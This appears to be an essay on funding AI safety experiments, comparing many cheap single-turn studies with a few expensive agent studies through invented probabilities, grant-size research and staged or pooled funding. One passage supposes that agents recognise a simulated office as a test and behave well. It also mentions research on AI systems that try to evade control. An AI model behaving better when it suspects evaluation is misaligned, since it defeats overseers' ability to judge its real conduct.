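Waiting is the simplest way to save money, because Cottier estimates that the price of a given level of ability has been falling at least ninefold a year. Waiting suits warnings about a model that millions of people already use less well than questions that will still matter in a year, such as why agents lose track of old instructions. A researcher can also run the short version now, keep the scenarios, and add the long runs when they become affordable.

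A delay can also make a study impossible. Van der Weijden and colleagues wanted to check the original team's report of subliminal learning in OpenAI's GPT-4.1. By then the service for fine-tuning that model was gone, so they had to use open-weight models.

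## Should funders pay for a few expensive studies or many cheap ones?

Suppose a funder with $1 million for safety experiments can pay for either 100 single-turn studies at $10,000 each or four long agent studies at $250,000 each. Suppose also that each single-turn study has a 1 percent chance of a decisive finding, one that changes what AI companies or governments do, and each agent study has a 15 percent chance. All of these numbers are invented, because nobody has measured how often either kind of study succeeds.

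If the studies succeed or fail independently, the funder's chance of getting at least one decisive finding is:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − chance per study)^(number of studies)

The 100 cheap studies together have a 63 percent chance, compared with 48 percent for the four expensive ones. One expensive study costs as much as 25 cheap ones, which together have a 22 percent chance, so an expensive study would need a better chance than that to be worth its price.

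The cheap studies might not be independent, though. Suppose there is an even chance that single prompts can't show the effect at all, perhaps because it only builds up over dozens of turns. Then all 100 studies could fail for the same reason, and their combined chance of finding the effect drops to 32 percent. The expensive studies are the better choice if the funder puts the chance of this shared failure above about 25 percent.

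The funder could also split the money, paying for 25 cheap studies first and then three expensive ones. The results of the cheap studies might help it pick better expensive ones, raising each expensive study's chance of success from 15 to 20 percent.

| Plan for $1 million | If single prompts can show the effect | If there is an even chance that they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cheap studies | 63% | 32% |
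| 4 expensive studies | 48% | 48% |
| 25 cheap, then 3 expensive | 52% | 45% |
| 25 cheap, then 3 better-chosen expensive | 60% | 54% |

The 54 percent figure is too high. If single prompts can't show the effect, they probably can't help the funder choose which expensive studies to run either. If screening helps only when the cheap design works, the last plan has a 49 percent chance, about the same as spending everything on expensive studies.

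### More of the same doesn't cure a blind spot

Doubling the budget to $2 million would raise the chance from 48 to 73 percent for the expensive studies, but only from 32 to 43 percent for the cheap ones. No budget could raise the chance for the cheap studies above 50 percent.

Varying the design helps more than adding studies. If the funder divided the 100 cheap studies among ten different designs, each with its own even chance of being blind, the chance of at least one finding would rise from 32 to 39 percent. The average number of findings would stay the same.

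Expensive studies can also share a blind spot. If all four used the same simulated office, and there were a one in five chance that agents recognised it as a test and behaved well, the 48 percent would fall to 38 percent.

*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) models this choice formally for companies that test changes to a website. A company has many ideas and a limited number of users to test them on. Testing an idea on n users gives an estimate of its value, with a random error inversely proportional to the square root of n.

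The company should run a few big tests if most of the value comes from ordinary ideas with small effects, because small tests of those ideas are too noisy to change anyone's mind. If most of the value comes from rare, enormous successes, it should test as many ideas as it can, because even a small test will reveal those successes. Under the model's main assumptions, which case applies depends on whether the third moment, the average of the cubed values, is finite.

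Azevedo and colleagues studied about 1,500 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing and found that successes were so uneven that their variance appeared to be infinite. They concluded that Bing, whose average test used about 20 million users, should run more tests with fewer users in each.

Safety research may well have a similar pattern of rare, large findings. Emergent misalignment was big enough to show up in answers to eight questions. But in the Bing model, a small test is a noisier version of a large one and would find the same thing with more users. A single prompt is not a noisy version of a 200-turn task. So the model supports running a few rollouts on each of many scenarios, but it is little help in deciding whether to replace long tasks with short ones.

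### An expensive study with too few runs

Funders can also waste money by paying for an elaborate agent study but too few runs. A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect.

Suppose a team spends $200,000 building a simulated company and has $50,000 left for runs. If each run costs $429, the median for GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy network, the team can pay for 116. It wants to test whether a warning in the agent's instructions reduces misbehaviour. Suppose the warning actually cuts the rate from 20 to 10 percent. With 58 runs per condition, the team has about a one in three chance of detecting this effect. To reach the usual 80 percent power, it would need about 200 runs per condition, costing another $122,000.

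If the 15 percent chance of a decisive finding assumed 80 percent power, the underpowered version has about a 6 percent chance. Four underpowered studies would use up the $1 million and have a 22 percent chance of producing at least one decisive finding, while two properly powered studies would cost about $744,000 and have a 28 percent chance.

An underpowered study can mislead even when its result is statistically significant. With 58 runs per condition, only an observed difference of about 13 points or more is significant, but the true difference is 10. Any significant result in the right direction therefore exaggerates the effect by at least 30 percent, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

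*Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (2026) describes the same problem in website testing, where many claims of large improvements come from small experiments. The project retested four popular design changes in eight experiments with a median of 2.4 million users, and still lacked the statistical power to measure effects on revenue per user. Agent studies shouldn't need nearly that many runs, because the website tests were meant to detect changes of only 0.3 to 2.2 percent.

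Some expensive studies need very few repeats. *Agents of Chaos*, for example, tested only whether certain failures could happen. But a funder considering a $250,000 comparison should ask how large an effect the research team expects and how many runs it would take to detect it.

### Do larger grants produce more?

Researchers in other fields have real data on how results change with the size of a grant. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, looked at 374 Canadian university researchers who received grants from the country's natural sciences council in 2002. They compared the size of each grant with the researcher's papers from 2003 to 2006 and the citations to those papers, using this relationship:

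impact = a × funding^b

If b is below 1, returns diminish, and two small grants achieve more in total than one large grant. If b is above 1, the large grant is better value. These are their estimates of b:

| Measure of impact | Animal biology | Chemistry | Ecology and evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers published | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations to the researcher's best-cited paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
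| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

A value of 0.40 means that researchers with twice the money published about 32 percent more papers. Seven of the 12 estimates were clearly below 1 and none was clearly above it. But all three estimates for total citations were statistically indistinguishable from 1, so by that measure large grants may have been as good value as small ones.

Grant size explained at most 28 percent of the variation between researchers. When results are this unpredictable, funding two researchers instead of one gives the funder two chances at an exceptional paper. Fortin and Currie calculated that the most-cited paper by a researcher with twice the average grant would have 58 percent more citations than the most-cited paper by a researcher with an average grant. But it would have 14 percent fewer citations than the most-cited paper by either of two researchers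 with average grants. The pair would also produce a larger number of highly cited papers, by 20 percent.

The council also wasn't good at predicting who would make the best use of extra money. Researchers whose grants grew in the next four years did not, on average, increase their output.

This is harder to apply to AI safety, where funders often have to pay the researcher as well as the research expenses. The Canadian grants paid for supplies, students and fieldwork, while universities generally paid the professors, so splitting a grant in two gave the council a second professor's time for free.

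Adding salaries greatly changes the invented example. Suppose each cheap study takes one person three months and each expensive study takes one person a year, at the MATS rate of $76,800 a year. The funder can then afford 34 cheap studies, with a 29 percent chance of at least one decisive finding, or three expensive ones, with a 39 percent chance. The expensive studies have the better chance even if single prompts have no blind spot. If each expensive study needed two people for a year, the funder could afford only two, with a 28 percent chance, about the same as for the cheap studies.

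### What the wider research shows

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviews 92 papers on whether funders should concentrate their money or spread it out. Nineteen of them tested how grant size related to results. In 17 of those, larger grants brought no benefit, did harm, or had benefits that levelled off or shrank above some size. The other two found that more money helped but didn't check whether the benefit tailed off.

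The amount of funding at which returns started to diminish varied widely. In grants from the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, labs gained only modestly from funding above about $250,000 to $300,000. For basic research at the US National Institute of Mental Health, returns diminished only above about $4.5 million, though that figure is for a whole project.

One comparison in the review bears on how well funders choose. In 2009, an economic stimulus law paid for 165 heart, lung and blood research projects in addition to the 458 that the responsible institute funded normally. The stimulus grants were smaller, with a median of $1.03 million compared with $1.87 million for the regular grants, but had about the same citation impact per dollar.

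The review also collects arguments for concentrating money. Large groups can afford equipment that small ones can't, and stable funding helps them attract talented staff. Fewer, larger grants also require less administration. Critics reply that leaders of large groups spend nearly all their time on grant applications and management, and that reviewers who can fund only a few projects tend to pick safe ones. Most of the papers favour spreading money more widely, but many are opinion pieces.

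Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* found that Japanese life scientists with larger grants tended to generate more new topics each, but that the smallest grants produced the most new topics for the money. Applicants and funders may therefore prefer different grant sizes.

None of this research was about AI safety. More than half of the papers in the review focus on the United States and Canada, and nearly half cover medicine. Most of the studies of grant size measured success by papers and citations, but a safety test that leads a company to delay a dangerous model might produce few of either.

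Grant size is also a poor measure of what an experiment costs. A biologist with a large grant may run hundreds of cheap experiments, so diminishing returns to grant size don't necessarily mean diminishing returns to long agent runs.

### Are small teams more original?

Advocates of small grants often cite Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. To tell whether a paper opened a new direction, they looked at the later papers that cited it, its references, or both:

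disruption = (N₁ − N₂) ÷ (N₁ + N₂ + N₃)

N₁ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N₂ is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N₃ is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper. A score near 1 means later researchers stopped citing the older work, while a negative score means they mostly treated the paper as an extension of it.

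Papers by small teams scored higher on disruption. Among single-author papers, 8.6 percent were in the most disruptive 5 percent of all papers, compared with 1.4 percent of ten-author papers. James Evans said in UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech* that funders should "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank", backing many small, unconnected efforts and expecting most to fail.

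Huang and Xie (October 2026) argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that the result mostly reflects how the score works. Large teams cite more references, and a longer reference list makes it more likely that a later paper will happen to cite something on it, which lowers the score. When they randomly deleted references from large teams' papers until the lists were as short as single authors', the pattern reversed. They then scored each paper against one reference at a time and averaged the results, which also favoured large teams.

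Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* that the new measure makes nearly every important paper look disruptive. Their example is a 1995 paper that extended a discovery about ultra-cold gases from rubidium to sodium and won a Nobel Prize. The old measure gave it −0.55, which classed it as work that built on an earlier breakthrough, while the new one gave it +0.61.

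The difference comes from how the score is calculated. Suppose 1,000 later papers cite a paper and only 300 cite one of its obscure references. Even if all 300 also cite the paper, the score for that reference is (700 − 300) ÷ 1,000, or +0.4. Obscure references can't produce a negative score, and most reference lists contain many of them.

Lin and colleagues also compared papers with reference lists of the same length. Those with several authors were still more likely than single-author papers to be among the 5 percent that built most strongly on earlier work. This supports half of the original claim, but it doesn't show that small teams remain more likely to produce the most disruptive papers.

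The dispute has limited relevance for AI safety funders. The original study found its pattern in about 90 percent of disciplines, but computer science and engineering were exceptions, possibly because the data left out conference papers. Team size is also a poor guide to an experiment's cost, since two people can spend $250,000 on agent runs and a team of 20 can write a set of short questions.

In the same study, Wu and colleagues also found that among papers acknowledging money from major government funders, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. Perhaps reviewers preferred safe proposals, or teams felt bound to do what they had proposed. If so, a funder who wants original work from small grants should let researchers change their plans.

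### The case for large grants

Coefficient Giving has moved toward very large grants. Its biggest in AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, previously chief scientist at UK AISI. The foundation's staff also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on keeping AI systems under control even if they try to evade that control.

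The foundation thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, and organisations need time to hire and plan, so it values money today more than money in two years. Through Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026), it is also looking for people to found ambitious new organisations.

Resolution wants to combine theory with automated research. It argues that this takes a big organisation with lots of compute, according to *Open Thread 445* on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it expects to need still more compute or staff later.

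A large grant can pay for many cheap studies. One percent of Resolution's grant would cover 160 studies at $10,000 each. A large organisation can also drop a failing study and start another the same week, while an independent researcher might have to write a new application. But the same few people choose all the studies, which makes shared blind spots more likely.

Large grants also save the funder's time. If a grantmaker needs two days to review an application, 100 small grants take 200 working days and four large ones take eight. Coefficient Giving is shorter of staff time than of money, so it has good reason to prefer large grants even if small ones would achieve more per dollar. A funder with plenty of reviewers and little money has good reason to prefer small grants in that case.

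### The case for small early grants

Manifund tries to make up for the shortage of grantmakers by regranting. It gives people who know the field, many of them employees of AI companies, a budget to grant as they choose. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because many people know of a few excellent opportunities that nobody else has noticed.

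Its best-known example is Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to alignment. Four regrantors gave Timaeus its first $143,000 in 2023. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, which then received the $160 million. Manifund treats the grant like an early investment in a start-up and calculates that it has grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund has spent on all its regranting.

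That calculation measures success by how much money another funder later provided. Coefficient Giving's confidence in Resolution is some evidence that the early grant was good, but it isn't a research result. Timaeus also can't take all the credit, because only four of the seven founders Resolution lists came from Timaeus. The other three came from UK AISI.

Manifund has a financial interest in the argument. It made the argument while raising money for its 2026 programme, and it asks donors to put 5 percent toward its running costs. It also chose which grants to feature, but it publishes a list of all its grants, so others could check how many failed.

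Manifund's other successes are mostly grants for people's time. It paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Rob Long, who studies whether AI systems could be conscious. He later founded Eleos AI, which assessed the welfare of Claude Opus 4. Manifund also gave $190,000 to a PhD student and an undergraduate for WMDP, a set of about 3,600 questions that tests whether a model has knowledge useful for making weapons or hacking. WMDP became the standard test for research on removing such knowledge from models.

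A funder that counted only tokens would have called WMDP a cheap experiment, but the $190,000 went on consultants to develop the questions.

### Is one experiment worth $50,000?

Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with each dollar, worry that organisations think carefully before hiring someone but hardly question an experiment that costs $10,000 to $50,000, even though a team can spend that much in days. Donating $50,000 to a leading health charity could save several lives.

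Others reply that these sums are small next to a salary, and that a project worth a researcher's time is almost certainly worth $10,000 of computing. This is convincing for a $10,000 experiment. If the researcher is paid $76,800 a year, the experiment adds 13 percent to the cost of a year's work, so it has to make the work only 13 percent more valuable. A $50,000 experiment adds 65 percent and deserves the kind of scrutiny a new hire would get. The simplest check is to ask what the team would do differently depending on the result.

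A harsher view is that donors should pay for hardly any experiments of this kind. AI companies already run many of them, and tests on today's models may not reveal how a far more capable one would behave. The overlap with companies' work is a good reason to favour questions that they neglect or have an interest in avoiding. The doubt about more capable models counts against cheap experiments as much as expensive ones.

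### Paying in stages

In the invented example, screening failed when the cheap studies couldn't detect something that the expensive ones could. A funder can avoid this by making the first stage a small version of the expensive study. This is affordable at current prices, since $10,000 pays for about 2,000 runs of 50 turns on GPT-6 Astra, or about 60 runs at $168 each, the typical cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy.

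If the 25 first-stage studies used long tasks and each still had a 1 percent chance of a decisive finding, the staged plan would have a 60 percent chance of success, whether or not single prompts could show the effect. This assumes the pilots are as reliable a guide to promising studies as they were in the example.

Even a pilot that finds nothing exciting can show whether the simulated environment works, how often agents reach the situation the team cares about, and roughly how often they then misbehave. The team can use those rates to work out how many runs the full study needs.

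The funder should decide on the second payment using these practical results. If it funds only the pilots with the most dramatic findings, it will tend to pick those whose results were inflated by chance, and the full studies will often find smaller effects. Agreeing on the conditions for the second payment in advance would also save time, so that the model in the pilot is still current when the full study starts.

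Manifund plans to fund its regrantors in a similar way, starting each with perhaps $100,000 and giving more to those who make promising grants. It will have to judge those grants early, though, and the Timaeus grant took about three years to look like a success.

### Pooling credits

Researchers often don't know at the start how many tokens they will need. Suppose a funder supports 50 teams, and each has a 20 percent chance of needing $20,000 for a long agent study and otherwise needs $1,000. Giving every team enough for the worst case would cost $1 million, and most of the money would go unused. A shared pot of $350,000 would have about a 97 percent chance of covering every team.

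The saving depends on the teams needing money for unrelated reasons. If a new model comes out and they all want to test it in the same month, the shared fund will run out. A funder could keep a reserve for such months, or let teams book large runs in advance.

Astronomers already depend on shared equipment that few could afford alone. *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019) compares the small teams behind new scientific ideas to start-ups and describes access to observing time as their incubator. Funders can buy more inference credits within hours, much faster than they could add telescope time.

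Funders can also pool their money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announces $7.5 million for UK AISI's Alignment Project and argues that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe, so outsiders should be free to pursue different ideas. Pooling saves each donor from reviewing applications separately. But one selection process then decides which ideas get the combined money, which could reduce the variety that OpenAI says it wants.

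### One set of runs for many teams

A funder could also pay for one large collection of agent runs and let many teams analyse it. At $5 for a 50-turn run on GPT-6 Astra, $250,000 would pay for 50,000 runs. The remaining $750,000 of the original million could support 75 teams at $10,000 each.

If neither plan had a blind spot, 75 cheap studies would have a 53 percent chance of a decisive finding, compared with 63 percent for 100. But teams with access to the shared collection of long runs could look for problems that build up over many turns. If this cut the chance of a blind spot from 50 to 20 percent, the 75 studies would have a 42 percent chance of a decisive finding, compared with 32 percent for the 100 single-turn studies. Four expensive studies would still do better, at 48 percent, unless the collection also raised each team's chance from 1 to 1.2 percent.

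Experience in other sciences supports the general idea. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that science often advances through expensive shared resources, such as telescopes, particle accelerators and large databases. *Science policies*, a survey by evolutionary biologists of research funding, questions large grants for star researchers but acknowledges that some breakthroughs require a lot of money.

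Agent runs go out of date much faster than telescopes. A collection of runs from one model may be of little use for studying its successor a year later, and analysts can't change the experiment afterwards. Any flaw in the simulated office or the scaffold would also affect all 75 teams.

The funder could reduce these risks by spending only $100,000 of the $250,000 at first, which would pay for 20,000 runs spread over several environments. The teams could study those runs and then propose how to spend the other $150,000, such as by rerunning the same tasks with one instruction removed or on a newer model.
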